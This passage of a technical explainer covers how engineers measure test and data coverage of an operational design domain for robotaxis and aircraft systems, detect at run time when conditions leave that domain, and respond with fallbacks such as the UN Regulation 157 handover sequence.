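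Testing the condition separately is far easier. If the detector makes no errors on about 300 independent images of fog at night, the developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate there is below 1 per cent. A random sample would need about 300,000 images to include that many. But this error rate is also an average, taken over foggy nights, and it could hide repeated failures to detect people in dark coats or cyclists without lights. A claim that the car is safe everywhere in its ODD covers all of these combinations, including ones the developers never thought to test separately.

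## Measuring how much of a domain the tests and data cover

The robotaxi's makers can test fog at night on its own, but a written domain contains many conditions that can occur together. Twenty attributes with 4 values each have 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and running them all at one simulated test per second would take almost 35,000 years. Engineers therefore count a smaller set of items and report coverage, the share of that set that their tests or data have exercised. The score depends heavily on which items they choose to count.

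### Values, pairs and triples

Attribute coverage measures how many individual attribute values have been tested. Twenty attributes with 4 values each have 80 values in total, and four tests can include them all. But full attribute coverage can still miss combinations of values. For example, a robotaxi that has driven only on a dry night and a rainy day has covered both kinds of weather and both kinds of light without driving in rain at night.

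Combinatorial coverage counts combinations of *t* values, where *t* is a small number. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as

*t*-way coverage = distinct *t*-value combinations in the tests / all valid *t*-value combinations

Twenty attributes with four values each form 190 pairs of attributes. Each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 3,040 value pairs in total. The attributes also form 1,140 triples with 64 combinations each, or 72,960 value triples. Every test contains 190 value pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include all 3,040. Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array.

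The word "valid" excludes combinations that cannot occur. In a small example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), these exclusions reduce 36 possible test cases to 34. If engineers wrongly declare a combination impossible, their score can reach 100 per cent without anyone testing that combination.

The argument for keeping *t* small comes from studies of software failures. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a medical device that failed when its altitude was set to 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, a fault that requires both values. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that, in a web server, one value caused about 40 per cent of failures, two together caused another 30 per cent, and three or fewer caused almost 90 per cent in total. *Our Research Program*, from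 NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn works, says that thousands of failure reports showed interactions among no more than six variables, so NIST regards 4-way to 6-way testing as strong assurance. For the 20 attributes, 6-way coverage requires at least 4,096 tests to cover 159 million combinations.

Pairwise coverage is much weaker. If 40 tests cover every pair of values, they can include at most 40 of the 64 value combinations for any three attributes. Across all sets of three attributes, they leave at least 27,360 combinations untested. One of these could be a pedestrian in a dark coat, in rain, at night.

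The studies also mostly concern conventional programs, in which a fault is often in a branch of code that runs under particular conditions. A neural network may instead get gradually worse as many conditions change together. Some evidence suggests that the approach carries over. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding that data sets with greater combinatorial coverage produced better models. But testing each combination once can miss a fault that appears only some of the time. If a detector misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in rain at night, a single test in those conditions has a 90 per cent chance of passing.

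### A grid for collision avoidance

For continuous attributes, engineers first have to divide each range into bins. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) did this for a vertical collision-avoidance system in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They wanted to test every combination of bins, which is stricter than covering pairs.

Their five attributes gave 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9, or about 55 million, combinations. They reduced this to 192,000 by treating the system's previous advice as a single bin and assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. The system's aircraft can climb or descend at up to about 53 feet per second, so in 10 seconds it can close at most 533 feet of vertical separation. If the two aircraft are more than 633 feet apart in height, they cannot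 come within 100 feet in that time. They also removed cases where the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

Nearly two million records from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62 per cent. The low score is unsurprising, because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage. The score is less useful than the list of missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios to run before checking coverage again.

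Stefani and colleagues say their reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination, but that assumes the network behaves sensibly in the combinations they removed. If two aircraft are moving apart and the network wrongly tells the pilot to reverse, the advice could create a conflict, but the test plan contains no such case. The tests could also miss a fault that appears only after one particular piece of previous advice, because any one of the nine values for previous advice fills the bin. The researchers acknowledge that a covered bin shows only that a test took place there, and that correct behaviour needs separate evidence.

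### Scenarios from recordings and from models

A grid describes single moments, whereas many hazards develop over several seconds, such as a car cutting in and then braking. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measure coverage with categories of scenario, such as "cut-in", and tags for relevant details, such as "truck". For each combination of tag and category, they count the recorded scenarios up to a chosen number *n*:

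coverage = sum of min(*n*, scenarios found) / (*n* × tags × categories)

They tried this on drone footage of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways, using 18 tags and 10 categories. With *n* = 10, coverage was 100 per cent. The rarest combination had 12 examples, so with *n* = 100 it contributed only 12 per cent of its possible score. None of the 18 tags describes weather or light, so a team could get a perfect score from recordings made entirely on dry afternoons.

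The researchers also found that about 75 per cent of the recorded driving time belonged to at least one scenario. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100 per cent, as would adding two categories as broad as "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway". Falsely detected scenarios can also raise the percentage.

Engineers can also generate scenarios from the domain description. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) combines the domain's conditions with 21 driving behaviours, which specify what the car must do as well as the conditions it drives in. One resulting test is a lane change in rain at 105 km/h into a two-second gap. The paper presents the 21 behaviours as an illustration and does not claim that the list is complete.

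Other software turns such descriptions into simulations. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) presents an open-source tool that translates abstract scenarios in ASAM's OpenSCENARIO language into concrete ones, so far only for highways. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses a language model to write unusual scenarios and maps parts of the domain description to parts of the model's prompt. It also cites an earlier, semi-automated pipeline that turns written domain descriptions into scenarios for the driving simulator CARLA. These tools reduce the work of testing, but a simulator can only reproduce effects that someone has built into it. If its wet asphalt does not reflect headlights, for example, running more rainy scenarios will not show how a system handles those reflections.

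### Exposure and risk

The measures above give common and rare conditions the same weight. Exposure-weighted coverage adds up how often each covered condition occurs, and risk-weighted coverage first multiplies each frequency by the expected harm per kilometre in that condition. Suppose the robotaxi's makers have tested everything in this table except rain at night, which they believe is 50 times as dangerous per kilometre as the other conditions.

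| Condition | Share of driving | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 70% | 47% |
| Rain, day | 15% | 10% |
| Dry, night | 14% | 9% |
| Rain, night | 1% | 34% |

Their tests cover 75 per cent of the conditions, 99 per cent of the exposure and 66 per cent of the risk. The risk figure is the most relevant to safety because, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out, rare but severe events can matter as much as frequent, milder ones. It is also the least certain, because the makers had to guess the risk of rain at night, the one condition they had not tested. If they had assumed that rain at night was no more dangerous than the other conditions, the figure would have been 99 per cent.

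Hans-Werner Wiesbrock of the Berlin firm ITPower Solutions proposes a way to obtain the exposure weights in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (September 2026). He argues that a single failure is weak evidence about a learned system, so testers need an error rate, which depends on the mix of tests, as in the example of fog at night. In his own example, the same program is 94 per cent accurate on a test set of mostly cats, 86 per cent on one of mostly dogs, and 90.7 per cent when the two are in the ratio he estimates for Germany.

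His method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things in a domain, their properties and their relations. Engineers divide each property into classes, such as weak and strong wind, and estimate how common each class is. They also describe how properties affect one another; for example, fewer pedestrians are out on rainy days. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination, so engineers don't have to fill in the table by hand. Testers can draw new cases at random from the model or use it to reweight old results.

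Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on driverless trains, including tracks, signals, road crossings and weather. He also reports that even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in his earlier experiments on a simple example. The train example shows that engineers can write such a model, but its probabilities still need checking against real railways.

Testers can also use the model to decide when to stop testing. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 1 per cent, the true rate is half that, and testers accept a 5 per cent chance of passing a system that should fail and the same chance of failing one that should pass. Wiesbrock's formula then gives about 3,100 tests. If the permitted rate is one in a million and the true rate is again half that, it gives about 32 million.

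Even a correctly weighted average can hide a failure in one group. Wiesbrock describes a detector that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin, so with equal numbers of each, its average is almost exactly at the limit. He proposes applying the limit to each group separately, which means running a full set of tests for each.

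### The coverage of a data set

The same measures apply to training data, where engineers can also compare two data sets. *Systematic Training and Testing* describes set difference coverage, the share of value combinations in one data set that are missing from another. The robotaxi's training recordings lack rainy nights, so the set difference is 25 per cent if the car meets all four pairs of weather and light in service. The comparison covers only labelled properties. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which sets out a process for finding gaps in existing driving data and planning new recordings, notes that a different camera viewpoint may make a model trained on passenger-car data less reliable. Two data sets could match on every road and weather label but differ in camera viewpoint.

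A data set can also contain every condition in the wrong proportions. In a second study, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, first check that every bin contains data and then compare the data with a target distribution. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for target shares *P* and actual shares *Q* is

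divergence = sum of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

If the target is half day and half night but 90 per cent of the images show daytime, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. This is a failure on the researchers' scale, where the failure range starts at 0.5, even though bin coverage is 100 per cent because both bins contain data.

The researchers applied the method to simulated aircraft encounters. The data on relative altitude filled 89.65 per cent of the bins but had a divergence of 1.04 from the target distribution, because most records had the aircraft within 500 feet of each other in height, while the target spread them over 2,800 feet in either direction. The researchers set the target using their own judgement and acknowledge that real encounters cluster near small differences in height, so the divergence may be partly due to the target.

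The same altitude data were rated "good" on a second measure, Cramér's *V*, but this may be due to a calculation error. The paper's formula is *V* = √(χ²/*n*), where χ² is a standard statistic for comparing distributions and *n* is the number of records. The researchers report that the χ² test rejected the data on time to closest approach at every number of bins they used. With 100 bins, rejection requires a χ² above 123. With at most 1.97 million records, *V* must then be at least 0.0079, but the paper gives 0.0013. The researchers seem to have also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one. Without that extra division, the altitude score would rise from 0.17 to about 1.7, far above their failure threshold of 0.4, and the two measures would agree.

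Both measures examine one attribute at a time and could miss a lack of rainy nights, so the researchers want a separate check on combinations of attributes. Rabe proposes checking completeness, whether each scenario has a minimum number of examples, and how the examples are distributed, but he has not yet run his planned tests on well-known driving data sets.

### Zero failures and unseen conditions

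A system that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails in a share *p* of situations, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three, and it is why some 300 images of fog at night, all processed without error, were enough for a limit of 1 per cent. The rule requires tests drawn at random from the conditions of use. The 40 tests in a covering array are not chosen this way, so passing them all does not show that the failure rate on the road is below 3/40.

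Good–Turing estimation, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses conditions that have not yet appeared. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose testers log 20 drives: 11 on clear days, 5 on clear nights, 2 on rainy days, 1 on a rainy night and 1 past a burst water main. Two kinds of drive appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next drive will be of a new kind is 2/20, or 10 per cent. The estimate comes from removing each drive from the log in turn and checking whether it would be new to the other 19. Only the rainy night and the burst main would be.

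The estimate does not show what the new kinds will be or how dangerous they are. It also depends on how the testers categorize drives. If they record only whether each drive took place by day or by night, no kind appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero, although the road has not changed. De Gelder and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly estimates the number of scenario types missed in testing.

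### Listed conditions and real miles

Real driving can include conditions that nobody has listed, but it takes a long time to produce evidence about rare events. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving is needed. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

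Developers and regulators now combine several kinds of evidence. De Gelder and colleagues describe a framework proposed at the United Nations that draws on scenarios for tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. Analysts can also count events that are more common than deaths. If a type of crash is 100 times as frequent as deaths, the first calculation gives 2.75 million miles instead of 275 million. But fewer minor crashes do not necessarily mean fewer deaths, since a car might avoid low-speed collisions and still fail to detect a pedestrian at night.

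Supporters of coverage measures argue that miles driven have no natural total, so nobody can say what percentage of the driving is complete. They add that testers can stage a child running out from behind a bus a thousand times, whereas a fleet that meets this on average once every million miles has a 37 per cent chance of not meeting it in its first million. Critics reply that a percentage of an incomplete list can be misleading. A fleet may meet a burst water main that nobody thought to list, and it will meet common surprises more often than rare ones.

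The case for the list is stronger for hazards that engineers can name, especially rare and severe ones, because waiting to meet them on the road is slow and dangerous. But a high score on the list is not evidence that the list is complete. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* calls for a separate argument that the unknown conditions add little enough risk. Real miles provide more direct evidence for that argument than the score does. If a fleet with 99 per cent coverage still meets a new kind of situation every week, its engineers should trust the road data over the score and extend the list.

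## Detecting at run time that a system is outside its domain

Engineers measure coverage before a vehicle enters service, but once on the road, the vehicle must detect when conditions fall outside the ODD. It uses a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds. The monitor depends on the vehicle's sensors to measure the current operational domain (COD), so a flooded street passes the check if the sensors wrongly register it as dry.

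A monitor has to estimate the current conditions, compare them with the ODD, predict whether the vehicle is approaching the ODD's boundary, and raise an alarm early enough for the vehicle to respond. The comparison is a logical check once the values are available, but the other steps are harder. Shakeri's model supports prediction by including a "local operational domain", the conditions at any chosen time and place, so a monitor can apply the same specification to points further along the route.

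Suppose the robotaxi approaches the flooded underpass at 40 km/h, or 11 metres per second. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres to stop, and half a second of processing adds almost 6 metres. The monitor therefore has to detect the water from about 37 metres away. If it can recognise standing water at night only from 10 metres, its alarm will be correct but too late to keep the car out of the water.

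### How a vehicle knows each condition

Conditions differ in how the vehicle learns about them and in whether anyone can settle them before the trip:

| Source | Example | Settled before the trip? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Road type, lane width | Yes, unless the road changes | Roadworks newer than the map |
| Clock | Daylight hours | Yes | A dark sky at noon |
| Dedicated sensor | Temperature, rainfall | No | A reading from one spot on the car |
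| External service | Forecasts, road closures | Partly | Delay or a lost connection |
| Learned perception | Standing water, faded lane lines | No | Missed conditions and false alarms |

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) points out that a complete safety case has to show that the vehicle will not leave its ODD. It offers four generic strategies for this and a way to categorise the conditions of each planned use. The monitor has fewer conditions to detect when the operator can settle more of them in advance. For example, a route planner can exclude unmapped streets, and a dispatcher can keep cars in the depot when heavy rain is forecast.

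The conditions at the bottom of the table are the hardest to detect. A burst water main, for example, isn't on any map or in any forecast, so the car depends on a learned model to detect the water.

### Boundaries that a vehicle can measure

A written limit may also refer to something the vehicle cannot measure at all. Shakeri gives the example of a car without a smoke detector. Its makers can add a detector, show that the car drives safely in smoke, or find a measurable quantity that can stand in for smoke.

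*Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (Torfah, Xie and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning a domain whose boundary is defined by quantities the vehicle can measure. The robotaxi's makers could simulate thousands of drives in fog, rain and dusk, recording what the car's instruments showed on each drive and whether its pedestrian detector worked well enough. An algorithm would then fit a rule that predicts success from the readings alone, such as "image contrast of at least 0.4, or speed of at most 20 km/h". The makers could search for simulated drives that the rule allows but in which the detector fails, add these to the data, and fit the rule again.

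A region drawn around recorded conditions shows only which conditions the system has encountered, whereas this boundary depends on how well the system performed. But the boundary cannot separate two situations that produce the same readings. Suppose that at a certain contrast the detector misses 20 per cent of pedestrians in fog and 1 per cent at dusk. If fog and dusk are equally common at that reading, the car must either accept an average miss rate of 10.5 per cent or stop driving in both. Adding the time of day to the rule would help, since dusk is unlikely to be the cause of low contrast at noon. The boundary's accuracy is also limited by how realistically the simulator reproduces fog.

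### Vision-language models as condition sensors

Training a separate detector for every condition in a taxonomy would take enormous effort. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, might recognise the conditions from their descriptions without further training. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), a study from Volkswagen and its academic partners, tested four such models.

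The researchers collected ten images for each of 232 conditions. Most were daylight images, and all were chosen to show the condition clearly. The researchers measured recall, the share of images for which a model named the correct condition. "Trigger conditions" in the table are properties of the surroundings that can cause trouble, such as hard-to-read signs.

| Category | Images | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
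|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road markings | 550 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 960 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 270 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 420 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 120 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| All | 2,320 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the conditions, and Ünal and colleagues conclude that the models are not good enough to serve as an on-board ODD sensor. They see more promise in using the models offline, such as to audit a route before a service opens, where people can catch their mistakes. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

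The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may suit applications where bad weather matters most, but this deserves caution because its lead over Gemini on weather amounts to about four images out of 120. Recall also ignores false alarms, so a model that named all 232 conditions for every image would have a recall of 1.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between the two best models. With a plain list of conditions, GPT-4o's recall was 0.40. Splitting the task among five "experts", for signs, weather and so on, raised it to 0.59, and also giving each expert a reasoning procedure raised it to 0.73. That version used about 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of instructions and five copies of each image, which is a lot for a check that a moving car has to repeat. Asking the model to review its own answers lowered recall to 0.36. Asking it to identify the type of street first,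 and then choose only from conditions that fit, lowered recall to 0.22, probably because a wrong street type ruled out the right answer.

On a second data set, Mapillary Vistas, which has fewer and more familiar categories, Gemini found 98 per cent of the objects, but 29 per cent of its detections were false. GPT-4o found 92 per cent, and 18 per cent of its detections were false. False detections are also a safety problem because they can trigger an unnecessary fallback, which the researchers note is a hazard in dense traffic.

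### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All the methods so far detect conditions that someone has named. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead flags inputs that are unlike the training data for any reason. It scores each input and rejects those with scores beyond a threshold.

Suppose the robotaxi's training images have a mean brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and a mean contrast of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A simple distance score is

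score = √(((brightness − 120)/20)² + ((contrast − 50)/10)²)

An image with a brightness of 60 and a contrast of 35 scores √(3² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.4. Engineers might choose a threshold that rejects 1 per cent of ordinary images. If the two properties are independent and follow bell curves, that threshold is about 3.03, so the detector rejects the image. Many detectors apply a similar calculation to features inside the neural network. Others reject an input if the network's confidence in its answer is too low.

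Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on a model that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft:

- The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach.
- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
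- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looked for signs that the model was making a mistake. It compared the model's internal features with those from its correct detections in training.

The researchers trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted a detection as correct only if it overlapped closely with the true runway. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

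| Monitors | Errors caught (share of all images) | Correct results rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught about half of the errors. But they also rejected 41 per cent of the images. The errors they caught made up 9.7 per cent of all images, and rejecting as many images at random would have caught about 8.2 per cent. The error rate among the remaining images was therefore only slightly lower than before. Dario and colleagues say that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

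They then corrupted the images with blur, fog, excess brightness and noise. With the mildest noise, the OOD monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8 per cent of the images, including many that the model handled correctly. With medium frosted-glass blur, it caught only about 16 per cent of the errors, so a corruption can cause errors without making any of the four properties extreme.

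Checking each property separately can also miss new combinations of familiar values, as a box-shaped domain does. The rainy night missing from the robotaxi's training recordings could pass every check, because the recordings include similar brightness on dry nights and similar reflections on rainy days.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The runway model was often right on images that the OOD monitor rejected and wrong on images that it accepted. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this would happen even with a perfect OOD detector. They simulated one using the known labels of their test images, and tested it with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two kinds of neural network. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It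 did worse when the images were altered versions of familiar ones.

It is unclear how much an input must differ from ordinary ones before it counts as unfamiliar. In one test, a network classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary images correctly. When researchers brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

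The 7 per cent figure also depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If only one image in 1,000 showed a new kind of object, that network would make about 63 errors on the familiar images and one on the new object. A perfect OOD detector would catch one of these 64 errors, or about 1.6 per cent.

Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by whether they reject wrong answers, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts the same standard. The standard is sensible, but it requires test images with known correct answers, and these may not include the unexpected inputs the system meets in service. An OOD alarm is still useful for such inputs because it shows that the developers' test results may not apply.

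Many detectors also measure unfamiliarity poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods that rely on a classifier's uncertainty or internal features. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous input, such as a distant figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. It can also produce similar internal features for a new kind of object and a familiar one, because it learned only the features that separate its existing categories. Li, Lu and colleagues find that larger models, more data and training on outliers do not remove these problems.

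### What theory allows

A detector has to learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, an extended version of a 2022 paper) examines when this is possible. The paper calls detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best achievable error rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

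Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs without restrictions on the distributions that familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from. If the two distributions overlap, no algorithm can reliably classify an input that both produce. Detection can fail even without overlap. Suppose a robotaxi's recordings contain no fog. Fog might be a rare part of the familiar distribution, or it might never occur in it. The algorithm gets the same recordings in both cases, so it must give the same answer about fog and will be wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

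*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* extends this result by proving that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, even if the amount of data needed may vary from one distribution to another. Detection does become learnable if the two kinds of input are always more than some known distance apart. The detector can then accept every input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it accepts nearly all familiar ones as the examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable without such a gap if the inputs do not overlap and one of the distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

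The guarantee based on a gap might apply to a snowstorm if all the training images show dry streets. It helps little at the edge of an ODD, because rain just below a limit, at 2.4 millimetres per hour, looks almost the same as rain just above it, at 2.6. A rain gauge is a better monitor for that kind of limit than an OOD detector.

### False alarms and repeated checks

An accurate monitor can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, because conditions outside the domain are rare. Suppose the robotaxi is outside its ODD in 1 check out of 1,000. Its monitor detects 95 per cent of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In 100,000 checks, the car is outside 100 times and the monitor detects 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms during the 99,900 checks inside the domain. The share of alarms that are true is

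95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

With ten checks per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm every ten seconds, and no passenger would tolerate a car that stopped that often. The monitor can reduce the number by requiring several checks to agree. If the errors in different checks are independent, the results are:

| Rule for an alarm | Outside cases detected | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are true |
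|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| Two checks out of two | 90% | 0.01% | 90% |
| Two checks out of three | 99.3% | 0.03% | 77% |

Requiring an alarm on two out of three checks raises the detection rate and lowers the false-alarm rate. The two further checks take only 0.2 seconds, in which the robotaxi travels just over 2 metres.

Successive checks are rarely independent. If a shadow looks like water in one image, it will probably look like water a tenth of a second later. Suppose half of the false alarms have a cause that persists from one check to the next. Two checks in a row then give a false alarm about 0.5 per cent of the time, instead of 0.01 per cent, and about 15 per cent of the alarms are true, instead of 90 per cent. Misses can persist in the same way. Checks from different kinds of sensor, or from different viewpoints, help more than repeated checks from one camera.

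Other information can also change how likely an alarm is to be true. If the car is outside its ODD in 1 check out of 10 during a cloudburst, 91 per cent of the original monitor's alarms in those conditions are true. A monitor with access to weather reports could therefore respond to a single alarm during a storm and wait for confirmation on a dry day.

### When the same sensors drive and monitor

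Errors are most dangerous when the same fault affects both the driving and the monitoring. If mud on the lens hides a pedestrian, it may also hide the evidence that the camera is obstructed.

Dario and colleagues argue that the OMS monitor in their runway experiment is vulnerable to corrupted images because it relies on the internal features of the model it checks. Their figures support this most clearly for noise. The monitor caught about 20 per cent of the model's errors on ordinary images but only 6 per cent under the heaviest noise, when the model failed on 82 per cent of the images. With the other corruptions it caught between 16 and 34 per cent of the errors, so relying on the model's features did not always make the monitor worse.

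*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific internal check, which rejects an estimate if the model's internal representation lacks the meaningful features the estimate normally relies on, even when the image looks normal and the model is confident. The check could catch estimates based on the wrong features, but it depends on the same camera and network as the estimates themselves.

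A separate sensor avoids that dependence but may be unable to detect the problem. In the runway experiment, the corruptions left the aircraft's position and attitude unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect them. Similarly, a rain gauge keeps working when mud covers a camera, but it cannot detect the mud.

The robotaxi could check its camera against its map. If the map shows a traffic light 40 metres ahead and the camera does not detect it, either the map is wrong or the camera, for whatever reason, cannot see well enough. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the camera can see well enough, because a lit signal is much easier to see than a pedestrian in a dark coat.

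## What a system does when it leaves its domain

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the car can still do something safe about it. For the robotaxi in a cloudburst, the possible responses range from staying in the depot to stopping in the middle of the street:

| Response | What the robotaxi does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | Stays in the depot | A forecast |
| Reroute | Avoids streets with underpasses | A known hazard and another way round |
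| Restrict speed or function | Slows down and keeps to certain streets | Enough working equipment to drive within tighter limits |
| Ask a human | Hands over or requests advice | Someone who can respond in time |
| Pull over | Leaves the traffic lane and stops | A free place within reach |
| Stop in lane | Brakes where it is | Working brakes |

The levels of driving automation require only some of these responses. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 must refuse to start outside their domain. Level 3 systems must ask a human to take over, and Level 4 and 5 systems must stop the car without human help. Designers decide whether to include rerouting and restricted operation.

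A car that cannot continue its trip performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, the one with the lowest risk available at the time. That risk may still be high, so *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier taxonomy that separates a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the risk is acceptable.

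### Driving within tighter limits

A car that has lost some of its abilities may not need to stop at once. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, proposed shrinking the ODD during a trip so that it contains only the conditions the car's remaining equipment can handle. They called the result a "restricted operational domain". One of their examples is a sensor failure that shortens the distance at which the car detects objects.

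Suppose such a fault cuts the robotaxi's detection range to 20 metres. The car needs half a second to process what it detects and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so its speed *v* has to satisfy

0.5*v* + *v*²/4 ≤ 20

The highest speed that does so is 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h. The car can finish its trip at that speed on quiet streets, but it would be a hazard on a road where everyone else drives at 60 km/h. The restriction therefore has to cover the choice of road as well as the speed.

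Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* describes a proof of concept for the University of Waterloo's automated research vehicle. Restricting the domain after a fault resembles the lower maximum speed that EASA accepts after an aircraft loses its high-speed protection. The monitor must also account for faults, because a fault can now put the car outside its domain even when nothing on the street has changed.

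Operators can restrict a whole fleet in a similar way. After floods in the southern United States in May 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo said it was limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

### Handover under UN Regulation 157

The driver of a Level 3 car may be watching a film when the car reaches the edge of its domain. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an approval rule for automated lane-keeping systems, sets out how the car must hand over control. It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h.

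The regulation distinguishes two kinds of event that require a handover. A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on its route. An unplanned event is likely to happen at some point, but the system does not know when. Examples include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. If the driver does not respond, the handover proceeds as follows:

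| Time since the transition demand | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and its own screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning escalates and includes vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | The minimal risk manoeuvre starts, with hazard lights |
| Standstill | The system switches off, and the driver must restart the engine before using it again |

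The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre. It may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver, or if it has a severe failure. After a severe failure, it may also start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds.

If the car holds its speed *v* for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it travels

distance = 10*v* + *v*²/8

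with *v* in metres per second:

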